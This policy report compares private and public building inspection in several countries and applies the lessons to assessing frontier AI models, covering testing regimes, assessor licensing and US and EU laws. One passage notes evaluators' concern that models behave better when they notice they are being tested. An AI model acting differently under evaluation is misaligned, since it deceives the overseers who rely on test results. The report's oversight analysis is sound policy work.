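New Zealand's Building Act 2004 abolished the Building Industry Authority and moved its work into a government department. It also replaced private certifiers with building consent authorities, which must pass an accreditation test and are almost all councils. Because the same law removed most private inspection and imposed an entry test on public inspectors, either change could have been responsible if inspection improved afterwards.

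Liability is still a problem in New Zealand. Under joint and several liability, an owner can recover the whole cost of a defect from any one party at fault. Building Performance's *Proportionate liability* (2025) explains that councils often pay for bankrupt builders and others who cannot pay, because councils do not go bankrupt. In one claim that the parties settled privately, ratepayers could have faced increases of $300 a year for 30 years, according to a government statement in Scoop's *Biggest Building Consent System Reform In Decades*. In New Zealand Legislation's *Building Amendment Bill*, the government blames the rule, among other things, for risk-averse behaviour and delays.

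New Zealand's Building Amendment Bill would make each party pay only for its own share of the liability. Owners would then bear the share of any party that had gone bust, so the bill would also require home warranties for new homes and for major renovations worth more than NZ$100,000. The bill had its first reading on 2 July 2026 and went to a select committee, according to MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system*. The government expected the change to take effect in 2027.

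New Zealand's experience suggests that equal liability rules can affect private firms and councils very unequally, because a small firm, unlike a council, can close. This gives a council good reason to be slower and fussier than a private competitor, however good its inspectors are.

### Australia: private certifiers with little supervision

Starting in the 1990s, Australian states let private certifiers, also called building surveyors, approve building work. The rules differ by state, including on whether a private surveyor can enforce the building code or only check compliance with it. In 2017 the country's building ministers commissioned a review from Peter Shergold, a former head of the federal public service, and Bronwyn Weir, a lawyer.

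*Building Confidence* (Shergold and Weir, 2018) made 24 recommendations. According to the Association of Consulting Architects' piece of the same title, Shergold and Weir saw conflicts of interest where the client or builder employs the certifier. But they also found public approving authorities unwilling to enforce standards during construction. Higgins, Hancock and Hibbard, lawyers who summarised the report, highlighted its finding that regulators had exercised almost no effective oversight of commercial building and had left firms building tower blocks largely unsupervised.

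Australia is therefore a poor test of how private certifiers perform under good supervision, because they seldom had it there. Several recommendations were meant to provide it. MinterEllison's *Remaining 14 Shergold-Weir Recommendations* lists a supervised training route for surveyors, a formal partnership between public regulators and private surveyors, and broad powers for regulators to monitor building work.

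Australian states and territories have moved at different speeds. The NSW Government (2019) promised the biggest overhaul of building laws in the state's history. Its 2020 legislation required designers to declare that their plans comply, and allowed the regulator to inspect apartment blocks, order repairs and stop a certifier from issuing the certificate that lets people move in. In 2016, Victoria barred builders from appointing the surveyor on a homeowner's behalf, and in July 2025 it replaced its building regulator with a commission that also handles disputes and home insurance. Both states kept private certifiers. About seven years after the review, the ACT Government's *National Building Confidence Report* found that the Australian Capital Territory had fully implemented eleven recommendations and partly implemented nine.

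Withholding the final certificate is probably the most useful of these powers. A developer who has sold flats off the plan needs that certificate to get paid, so the regulator can put a lot of pressure on developers even if it visits only a few sites.

### Van der Heijden on Australia and Canada

Most of these reviews looked at one country after something had gone wrong. *Privatisation of building code enforcement* (van der Heijden, 2010) compares two Australian and two Canadian regimes. According to van der Heijden's *One task, a few approaches, many impacts*, Canadian governments began to reform building control in the 1980s because of problems with municipal enforcement, and brought in private inspectors as an alternative.

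The study examines how each regime's design affects four goals: effectiveness, efficiency, accountability and equity. Enforcement falls mainly under effectiveness, and speed and cost fall mainly under efficiency. Van der Heijden notes that privatisation generally brings trade-offs between such goals, and explores whether particular designs lead to particular trade-offs. A government that reports only faster approvals therefore leaves out much of what it should measure.

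Van der Heijden advises governments to privatise with "utmost care" and names three features that might help. Private inspectors should be able to specialise, they should assess buildings and leave other tasks to the public side, and the two sides should complement each other rather than compete for the same clients. The English Panel's long-term plan, in which private firms inspect and public bodies enforce, fits this advice fairly well.

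The amount of private involvement matters too. In *Smart privatization*, Van Der Heijden argues from Australian and Canadian evidence that there is a threshold in how much private involvement a regime has. Good results from a regime with a few specialised private inspectors may not carry over to one where private inspectors do most of the work.

Four case studies can show how a rule changes people's behaviour, but another government cannot use them to estimate how many days it would save or how many defects its inspectors would miss.

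### Japan: one designer and many inspectors

After the Kobe earthquake, Japan opened building approval to private companies in a 1998 amendment, and the companies began work in 1999. Applicants could go to a private company or the local government. "The selling point of private agencies is speed," a construction official told The Japan Times for its article *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation*.

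Figures from Japan's infrastructure ministry (MLIT) suggest that the reform went well at first. The share of buildings that received a completion inspection rose from about 38% in fiscal 1998 to about 73% in fiscal 2004, and the number of illegal buildings fell from 12,283 to 7,782. The higher inspection rate is good evidence that more capacity produced more inspections. The fall in illegal buildings is harder to interpret, because the count depends on how hard the authorities look for them.

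In 2005 a Japanese architect, Hidetsugu Aneha, was found to have forged earthquake calculations. The Japan Times' *Trail to the epicenter of faulty math* (2006) reported 98 affected apartment blocks and hotels, 56 of them built by one client, Kimura Construction. Aneha told officials that three construction companies had ordered him to use less reinforcing steel or lose their business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety*. The head of one company said he had meant a reduction within the law.

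A private inspection company, eHomes, had repeatedly approved the forged designs before discovering the forgeries in an audit of its own approvals. The case is a strong argument for checking approvals a second time, because the audit caught forgeries that the first check had missed.

The ministry then planned visits to 105 of the country's 123 private inspection firms, with prefectures making some of those visits, and to 419 municipal offices, according to The Japan Times' *Rogue inspection dragnet widens*. NILIM, a government research institute, records that emergency inspections and sample surveys found many more bad cases. The ministry concluded that public reviewers had also done inadequate work, but still called opening inspection to private firms a rational choice. It was defending its own reform, though it had examined public offices as well as private firms.

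An editorial in The Japan Times suggested that competition might have weakened both private agencies and local governments. It argued that some agencies put profit before safety, while some local governments that competed with them lost the expertise to check designs. This is opinion, but it describes a risk in any mixed system. When private firms do most of the ordinary work, public staff get less practice and may be unable to judge the hard cases or the firms.

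The government's response, as listed by MLIT, included stricter approval and inspection, closer oversight of private inspection bodies, heavier penalties for architects, wider liability for home sellers and longer retention of drawings. From June 2007, the law also required peer review of submitted designs. Tokyo Reporter's *Architect Aneha shaking construction industry* blamed the new process for stalling the economy. That sounds overstated, but a compulsory second review needs a second set of qualified reviewers, whom the government has to find before the rule starts.

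### The Netherlands: compulsory private inspection

Since 1 January 2024, anyone who puts up a simple new building in the Netherlands has had to hire a private quality assurer. The rule covers houses, business premises of up to two storeys and small bridges. Municipalities no longer check the plans for these buildings against the technical rules, but they confirm that the paperwork is complete and can still enforce the rules. Renovations and more complex buildings stay under the old permit system. Clients can choose among private firms but cannot choose the municipality instead, so the firms do not compete with municipalities.

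The assurer studies the design, lists the main risks and writes a plan for checking them. It then monitors construction and, at the end, declares "justified confidence" that the building meets the rules. The owner needs this declaration to report the building complete and move in.

A public regulator, TloKB, approves inspection methods. The private organisations that own these methods (scheme owners) authorise the assurers who use them and are supposed to monitor how they do so. TloKB supervises the scheme owners and also visits building sites itself. According to an earlier minister, it checks quality on site at 5% of projects.

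The Dutch system has had enough assurers. Arcadis' *Monitorings- en (tussen) evaluatierapportage 2025* (2026), an interim evaluation for the government, counted 71 registered assurers and 5,118 new projects in 2025, up from 1,935 projects the year before. In its survey, 91% of assurers had no waiting time. But the three largest assurers handled more than 700 projects each, 44% of the year's total. An association of municipal building inspectors asked whether anyone could suspend an assurer of that size without halting work at hundreds of sites. A regulator of AI assessors would face the same problem sooner, because that field is so small.

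Supervision has worked less well. TloKB found that scheme owners knew too little about how assurers applied their methods and did too few on-site checks. Some assurers do not register all their projects, apparently in some cases to avoid the fee they owe the scheme owner, which makes those projects hard for TloKB to inspect. The minister is now arranging for TloKB to receive building notices directly. Of the 37 complaints TloKB received directly in 2025, only two contained enough detail to test in an inspection. Municipalities and assurers both told Arcadis that TloKB's oversight was a black box.

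TloKB had also approved a scheme whose owner works as an assurer and wanted to use its own method. TloKB pointed out that this was legal, but the arrangement made the company its own supervisor. The minister announced a rule against such arrangements in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening* (2026), a letter to the lower house of parliament.

The main dispute is over site visits. By the time TloKB's inspectors arrive at an unfinished building, the assurer has visited an average of 2.4 times, with averages for individual schemes ranging from 1.3 to 3. Arcadis warned that assurers who visit less can charge less, and recommended looking into a minimum number of visits based on the building's risks. The minister declined for now, arguing that TloKB had found no structural shortage of visits and that a fixed checklist conflicts with risk-based inspection.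 But municipalities and the fire service complain that some assurers barely visit, and the averages don't show whether they are right. England has had private inspection for longer, and its Panel favoured considering compulsory visits.

By the end of 2025, builders in the Netherlands had reported 1,130 projects complete, while 91 had ended without a declaration. Arcadis divides the 91 by all projects started and gets about 1%. Most of those projects are unfinished, so a comparison with completed projects is fairer and gives about 8%. In most of the 91 cases, the assurer lacked documents and had not found a definite breach. The municipality should then decide whether to act, but monitoring for 2024 found that most do not, according to the minister's answers to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2026). The Dutch system follows van der Heijden's advice to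 confine private inspectors to assessment, but this achieves little where municipalities do not follow up.

Some owners also struggle to find an assurer. People who buy an unfinished shell and fit the bathroom later may need an assurer for that work, and organisations for homeowners and developers told Arcadis that some assurers will not work for private individuals. These owners cannot turn to the municipality, as they could to a council in England, because it no longer does the technical check.

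Nobody knows whether Dutch buildings have improved. TloKB says assurers contribute substantially to quality because they catch faults. But the minister conceded to the Senate that no figures exist for quality under municipal inspection, so nobody can say whether municipalities caught more faults or fewer. Arcadis's survey covered municipalities and assurers well, but only 30 contractors and 12 clients or advisers responded. The minister also wrote that municipalities that have given up their old role view the system more favourably. This may be because they have learned to trust it or because they see fewer of its mistakes.

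In December 2025 the Senate passed a motion against extending the system, according to *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen EK over de Wkb december 2025* (2026), a ministry memo. The final evaluation is due in 2027.

### Other changes at the same time

Public inspection has also failed badly. Council inspectors passed the dangerous cladding at Grenfell Tower, and Japanese officials found poor reviews in public offices as well as private ones. A list of disasters under private inspection therefore proves little without a similar list for public inspection and the number of buildings checked under each system.

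Governments also tend to change several things together. In 1995, New Zealand allowed builders to use untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet. It had also dropped its building apprenticeship scheme, and inspectors and certifiers had few suitable courses. A leak that an inspector missed in 2000 could therefore do far more damage than the same leak missed in 1985. The Netherlands made contractors liable for more defects the same day private inspection began. If Dutch houses turn out better in 2027, the added liability may be as much the reason as private inspection.

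Timing also distorts the comparison. Reforms usually follow a scandal, when standards are at their worst or at least when people are looking hardest, so some improvement is likely under almost any new system.

The most common finding is that private inspectors were poorly supervised. Reviewers in New Zealand and Australia, and the regulator in the Netherlands, each found that supervisory bodies saw too little of the inspectors' work or lacked the power to act on it. Some of this agreement arises because reviewers called in after a failure naturally ask what the supervisor missed, but the Dutch finding came from routine monitoring rather than a review after a disaster. The evidence therefore supports funding the supervisor before licensing the inspectors more strongly than it supports any claim that private inspectors are better or worse than public ones.

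### Design choices and reported results

| Country | Who inspects, and who picks | Who enforces | Who pays for defects | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | The local council; no choice | The same council | Mainly the owner or developer, who certifies compliance | Aberdeen improved under a time-limited appointment; no measured comparison of defects with England |
| New Zealand, 1991–2004 | Council or private certifier; the owner picks | Council | Any party at fault can owe the full cost | Widespread leaks; a supervisor with too little power; no leak rate by type of inspector |
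| New Zealand since 2004 | Accredited authorities, nearly all councils | Council | The same, with a change to separate shares before parliament in 2026 | Councils often pay for others; the government reports delays and caution |
| Australia | Mostly private certifiers; the client or builder picks, with limits in some states | Varies by state | Parties at fault, usually in shares, with insurance and warranties | Conflicts of interest, reluctance to enforce and very little oversight of commercial building |
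| Japan | Private company or local government; the applicant picks | Local government | Designers, builders and sellers, with wider seller liability after 2005 | More completion inspections; forged designs approved; failures on both sides; slower approvals after peer review |
| Netherlands | Private assurer only, for simple new buildings; the client picks | Municipality | The contractor, for more defects than before 2024 | Enough capacity and short waits; uneven site visits, weak supervision and little enforcement; effect on quality unknown |

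## Deciding which assessments go to public evaluators and which to private assessors

A government has to decide which assessments its own evaluators will carry out before it can license an assessor or set a fee. England divided building control by how many people a failure could kill, and made a national regulator responsible for its tallest flats, hospitals and care homes. AI needs a finer division, because a single model may need both a test of whether it could help someone build weapons and a review of the company's paperwork, and few organisations are good at both.

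### What decides who audits in other industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at nine existing auditing regimes for a rule on dividing assessments between public and private bodies. Eight of the regimes are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

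The researchers scored each regime on conditions that might explain who does the auditing. Four of these make up what they call criticality: the harm a failure could do to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information an auditor sees. They also scored how concentrated the market is, how rare the necessary skills are, and how interested the public is. Some of the measures are crude. For example, they measured public interest by the number of Google News results.

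A government can divide the work within a single assessment between public evaluators and private assessors, as well as assigning whole assessments to one or the other. An audit can be split into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

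Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were high. Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps for choosing an auditor. The government first considers criticality. If the risks are grave or poorly understood, or if the auditor will see sensitive information, the auditor has to be independent of the company. If the audit is less critical, the government then considers efficiency, looking at who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most cheaply. A large number of audits favours private firms, because a public body cannot do them all. Finally, the government chooses the type of auditor that fits.

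Assessments can also go to a private auditor appointed by a public body, an option that Stein and colleagues place between a public body and a private auditor selected by the company. Such an auditor can bring specialist skills without depending on the company for its next contract, although they warn that many publicly appointed auditors also do consulting work that gives them a conflict of interest.

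Stein and colleagues describe how these regimes are set up but do not measure whether they work. They assume that a regime works well when the auditor's strengths fit the industry's conditions. By that logic, private auditing would be a good fit for company accounts even if accountants had won the job of auditing American companies by lobbying. They accept that politics also shaped these regimes. Because their logic does not prove that a given split between public and private auditors makes anyone safer, it is best used as a checklist of what matters.

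### Where advanced AI falls

Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66 and aviation 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 3, averaged over all the conditions, while company accounts and radio devices each scored 1.43. Scores for advanced AI ranged from 1.7 to 2.86. The bottom of that range is close to the score for financial securities and the top is above that for nuclear cybersecurity, so whether governments should treat AI like aviation or like accounting depends on how dangerous one thinks the models are.

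Stein and colleagues make more progress by considering each kind of AI assessment separately. They want public bodies directly involved in model tests that concern critical risks, such as those to national security, that require access to a model's internal workings, and that expose sensitive information. These tests have few agreed methods, so much depends on the tester's judgement, and an attacker could use a detailed result as instructions. There are also few leading developers, so even a slow public body might keep up.

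They would leave governance audits, tests without internal access and most security audits to private assessors under public supervision. Other industries have long experience of governance and security audits, and leaked findings from these audits would seldom harm the public. Tests that use only a model's answers are cheaper and more standardised, and competition might improve them.

Two of these assignments look weaker now than in 2024. If models behave better when they notice a test, as evaluators increasingly worry, their answers alone are less informative, and assessors will more often need to examine the models' internals. Security audits have also become more sensitive. An audit of how well a developer protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, produces a list of ways to steal them. Stein and colleagues allowed an exception for "certain kinds of security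 audits", and at the largest developers that exception may cover the most important audits.

The division of assessments between public evaluators and private assessors should also be able to change. In several industries, including aviation and healthcare, public bodies learned from continued access to information, wrote more standard guidelines and over time let private auditors do work they had once done themselves. A law that lists every test by name would make this hard. It would be better for the law to set the criteria and let the supervising regulator move tests between the two groups, with published reasons.

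### Three assessments compared

Suppose the government needs to know whether a new model with extensive knowledge of virology would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The test designers have to decide which steps an amateur would find hardest, and no government wants that list published. The testers also need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, or they will mostly measure the safeguards. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence on one such threat could take up to a dozen people.

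Tests whose results could be dangerous, such as those for biological weapons, should go to a public evaluator or a specialist it appoints. SecureBio, which tested Astra at OpenAI's invitation, could continue to do such work, but the government would choose it, vet its staff and secure its access. Depth of access is a poor basis for assigning these tests, because a biological-weapons test run through an ordinary chat window, without access to the model's internals, would produce results that are just as dangerous.

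Auditing a developer against its published safety framework mostly involves checking records and conducting interviews. If the framework requires two senior staff to approve each release, the auditor can pick several releases and look for the approvals. Private compliance auditors know how to do this. When the framework refers to a secret test of a model's weapons capabilities, the auditor only needs the public evaluator to confirm that the test took place and say whether the model passed.

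The regulator has to specify which document an auditor checks a company against, because a clean report may mean little if it is based on the less demanding of two documents. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's AI transparency law, SB 53, and keeps a separate safety policy of its own.

Stein and colleagues left out finished products such as hiring tools, but their criteria are easy to extend to them. An assessor might run a hiring tool on a set of old applications and compare the results for different groups. If it shortlists 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 similarly qualified women, the vendor should explain the difference. Private assessors should do most of this work, because the information is personal and commercial, with no weapons secrets, and there are far too many such tools for a public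 laboratory to test. But rejected applicants rarely learn why and are not the assessor's clients, so the regulator needs to set the method and repeat some of the checks.

| | Biological-weapons test | Audit against a safety framework | Check of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the assessor is wrong | Possibly mass deaths | Indirect, through a safeguard that nobody is applying | Unfair rejections, possibly in large numbers |
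| Sensitivity of the information | Very high | Mostly commercial, except for security details | Commercial and personal |
| Number of assessments | Few | Few | Many |
| Who develops the method | Public evaluator, with outside biologists | Regulator, with assessors | Regulator |
| Who collects the evidence | Public evaluator or a specialist it appoints | Licensed private assessor | Licensed private assessor |
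| Who judges it | Public evaluator | Private assessor, subject to review | Private assessor, with some repeat checks |

### The case for private assessors

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger role for private organizations. Under their plan, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company the plan covers must buy the services of one. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government checks their results and can take away their licences. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialist knowledge to write good technical rules, and that self-regulation would leave companies unaccountable to the public.

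AI expertise is scarce in government. According to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, but most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Using private assessors would therefore help only if a guaranteed market drew researchers away from the developers, which it might, since private assessors can pay more than a ministry.

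The best objection to Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets is that a government cannot always observe the results it asks for. It can find out whether the hiring tools approved by one private regulator treat women worse than those approved by another. It cannot compare regulators this way on engineered pandemics, because a careless regulator and a careful one would both report none until the first disaster. For rare catastrophes, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise that the scheme was meant to save it from hiring. Regulatory markets are therefore much more convincing for hiring tools than for weapons tests.

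*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American AI policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes a voluntary scheme. Private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers, who in return would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. This could bring developers in without a long fight over a mandatory regime, and they would know in advance what standard of care they had to meet.

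Protection from misuse claims would be worth a great deal to a large developer, so it would have a strong reason to look for the body that grants it most easily. Victims of misuse would lose a claim because of a certificate they had no part in. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, and this is one way that could happen. A law could give developers a reason to choose a careful body by cancelling the protection of every developer that a negligent body had certified, but this would work only if someone discovered the negligence.

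California has taken a step towards private provision. In September 2026, its governor signed one law that sets standards for IVOs and another that creates a registry of evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

### The case for public evaluators

Secrecy is the most obvious reason to keep some tests in government. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare AI testing with the work of FINRA, an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. They write that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An organisation that tests frontier models would soon produce such information, and its early access to every leading developer's models would make it a prime target for spies.

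However, public ownership does not make an organisation hard to spy on, and governments have long given security clearances to private contractors. Secrecy also hides an agency's mistakes from outsiders. So the argument supports strict control of certain information, but supports public testing only where the government cannot share what testers need to know with private assessors.

Another argument is that stopping a company from releasing a product is a use of state power, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for it. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call on Congress to create an expert agency that would, among other things, enforce rules on safety testing. As an example of what happens without one, they describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to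 its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

The officials who restricted Anthropic's models were part of an elected government, yet the public had little way to judge their decision. Published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal would do more for accountability than having civil servants run the assessments, and a law can require all three of private assessors too. Still, if an assessor and a developer disagree over whether a model is too dangerous to release, a public official has to decide.

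The strongest reason to use public evaluators may be that private assessors would have few clients. A market works best when an assessor can afford to lose a client. Quartz (2026) reports that the testing rules Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, and only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Few companies are that large. If an assessor had five such clients paying equal fees, offending one would put a fifth of its income at risk. Licensing more assessors would not help, because the number of clients would stay the same.

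But if there is only one public evaluator, nobody else is in a position to catch its errors. Because there are so few models to test, a government could afford to have a private assessor repeat some of the work. The shortage of clients is therefore a good argument against letting developers choose who runs the most serious tests, but a weaker argument against using private testers at all.

### The American proposals of 2026

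Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has twice set out a plan for mandatory outside testing, and both versions leave open whether the testers should be public or private. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed in June that qualified third parties test powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei calls the second option "regulatory markets", a term he takes from Hadfield and Clark.

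*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles, two of which concern outside assessors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, summarises these two in some detail. Government agencies, private organisations that they license, or both would carry out mandatory tests. Following the model of bank supervision, every frontier company would also have to take in embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. These evaluators could also come from the government or a licensed private organisation.

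In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of a dangerous model. The most important change in the November plan is that the government could also block training and use inside the company, subject to a defined administrative process. The state decides, whoever does the testing. This isn't true of every company's plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block deployment.

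Amodei also disagrees with Ball about liability. Under his proposal, companies would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they complied with the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His position fits a mixed system better, because companies have less reason to look for a lenient assessor if the certificate doesn't protect them in court.

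If a test can stop a product, its result also matters to the developer's rivals. The Hot Air column argues that the outside evaluators depend on Anthropic and the people around it, and would end up policing its competitors. The column offers little evidence for this, and Accenture, whose evaluators Anthropic is embedding, hardly fits the description. But the field is so small that many assessors will have business ties to some developer, or share former colleagues or donors with it. A public evaluator is easier to keep free of such ties, which is another reason to give it the tests that can lead to a ban.

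Trade secrets are also a reason to give embedded evaluations to public evaluators. thezvi reports that developers have not given embedded evaluators all the employee-like access that was promised, because the companies have intellectual property to hide. A developer has more to fear from a private evaluator whose firm also works for its competitors than from a civil servant who cannot take on other clients.

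In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, to which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues responded in an article that the Council on Foreign Relations published as their own view. They think such a body could work if its designers resolve five issues: its independence, its handling of national security secrets, its legitimacy with allies and the public, its access to models and talent, and the weakness of current measurement.

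The main recommendation is to separate three functions that FINRA-style plans tend to combine. People paid entirely with non-industry money would define what counts as safe and tested. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organisation experienced in classified work, could work with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Developers' funding and the access they give would be tied together over several years, so that developers could not quietly withdraw either.

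Stein and colleagues would have public bodies directly involved in the most dangerous tests. Nguyen and colleagues disagree. They want a small group with security clearances to pass on intelligence that improves the tests, but they don't want the government to write them. They propose three levels of disclosure, with ratings for the public, detailed findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They fear that the testing body would otherwise become an arm of the intelligence services, which allied governments would be slow to trust.

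The two positions are closer than they look, because RAND in this role would resemble Stein and colleagues' publicly appointed auditor. Whether it counted as one would depend on who could dismiss it. For biological weapons, though, a government would probably have to help write the tests, because it holds much of the secret knowledge they rely on. Nguyen and colleagues' arrangement seems better suited to tests for deception or loss of control, where most of the expertise is outside government.

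They also advise certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring. They warn against certifying a model at a single point in time, because models change quickly and the science of testing them is immature. A government that followed this advice would shift much of its assessment work from testing to auditing, and therefore towards private assessors.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act already splits one kind of assessment between private and public bodies. Under Article 43, a company generally needs a notified body to assess a high-risk biometric system, such as one that identifies people from camera footage, before selling it. The company can choose any notified body designated for the work. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For police and migration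 uses, this is normally a data protection authority, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The same face-recognition software could therefore go to a private assessor when a company buys it and to a public evaluator when the police do. The technical work may be identical, but police information is more sensitive and the state can do more harm to someone it has wrongly identified. Stein and colleagues include both factors in their definition of criticality. The drawback is that one public body checks what another wants to use, much as English councils check their own building projects. Giving the job to an independent data protection authority reduces this conflict of interest.

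As an exception for both groups of buyers, a company may assess its biometric system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives delays to those standards as one reason the EU postponed the rules for biometric, police, migration and recruitment systems to 2 December 2027. Once the standards exist, notified bodies may have less of this work than they expect.

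The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, introduced the postponement. The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would also have changed who assesses some of the high-risk systems that need an outside assessment. The Commission itself would have assessed a system if the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, or if the system was part of a very large online platform. It could have delegated the work to notified bodies acting on its behalf, with the company paying the fees. Parliament and the member states altered the proposal before adopting it as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), so the Commission's present powers depend on the amended Article 75 of the Act. The original proposal is still a useful example of how to put a public body in charge of a class of assessments and let it decide case by case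 whether to use private staff.

For most other high-risk systems listed by use, including hiring tools, the Act requires no outside assessor. The company checks its own product against the rules and declares that it complies, and public authorities can investigate later. Stein and colleagues would not accept even an auditor chosen by the company unless the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. Hiring tools may eventually meet both conditions, but the EU settled on self-assessment before the standards were ready.

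## Licensing private assessors

A government that leaves some assessments to private assessors has to decide who may do them. As of the end of 2026, nobody holds a licence to assess frontier models. Congress has a detailed bill, several American states have enacted parts of a system, and the EU has fuller rules for finished high-risk products.

### The bill and the laws in outline

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It was referred to two House committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion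 and spent at least $10 billion on AI development would have to hire a licensed IVO. Smaller developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, but would not have to hire an IVO.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out gaps in these thresholds. A company that spent far more than $10 billion before it earned much would escape the IVO requirement, which applies only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to train equally capable models with less computing could fall outside the law.

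California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) will require AI auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) will have the same agency designate auditors with demonstrated expertise as independent verification organisations (IVOs). SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. But if someone sues a developer over harm, SB 813 treats an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

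*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 for frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

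Connecticut will try licensing on a small scale. Its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The auditing firm BABL AI says the pilot starts on 1 July 2027. Virginia has so far chosen only to study licensing.

### Who needs permission

The FRONTIER Act would license only the assessors who judge whether a very large developer's safety measures are adequate, so compliance auditors would need no licence. King defends this by arguing that checking whether a company followed its framework is much lighter work than judging the framework. That is probably true, but licensing also lets a regulator stop an auditor from practising. If a compliance auditor signed off records without reading them, the bill would give no official the power to bar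 it from working for other clients.

California's rule is broader. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" there without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures what a model can do seems to fall outside this definition, so METR and SecureBio might never have to register for their usual work.

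SB 813 is less clear about such groups. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but another clause lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. The agency will have to settle whether it can designate a laboratory that only does testing as an IVO.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought the agency's deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and to open the register by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The order does not change the date on which unregistered auditing becomes illegal, which Mondaq still gives as 1 January 2029, so registration will be voluntary for 13 months. The rules may change again before 2029, since in November 2026 a state panel recommended full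 licensing, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Proof of competence

An applicant for a licence under the FRONTIER Act would have to submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers make them. The plan would also have to identify the subcontractors it would use and describe the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Expert panels on particular dangers could advise the Under Secretary on granting or revoking licences.

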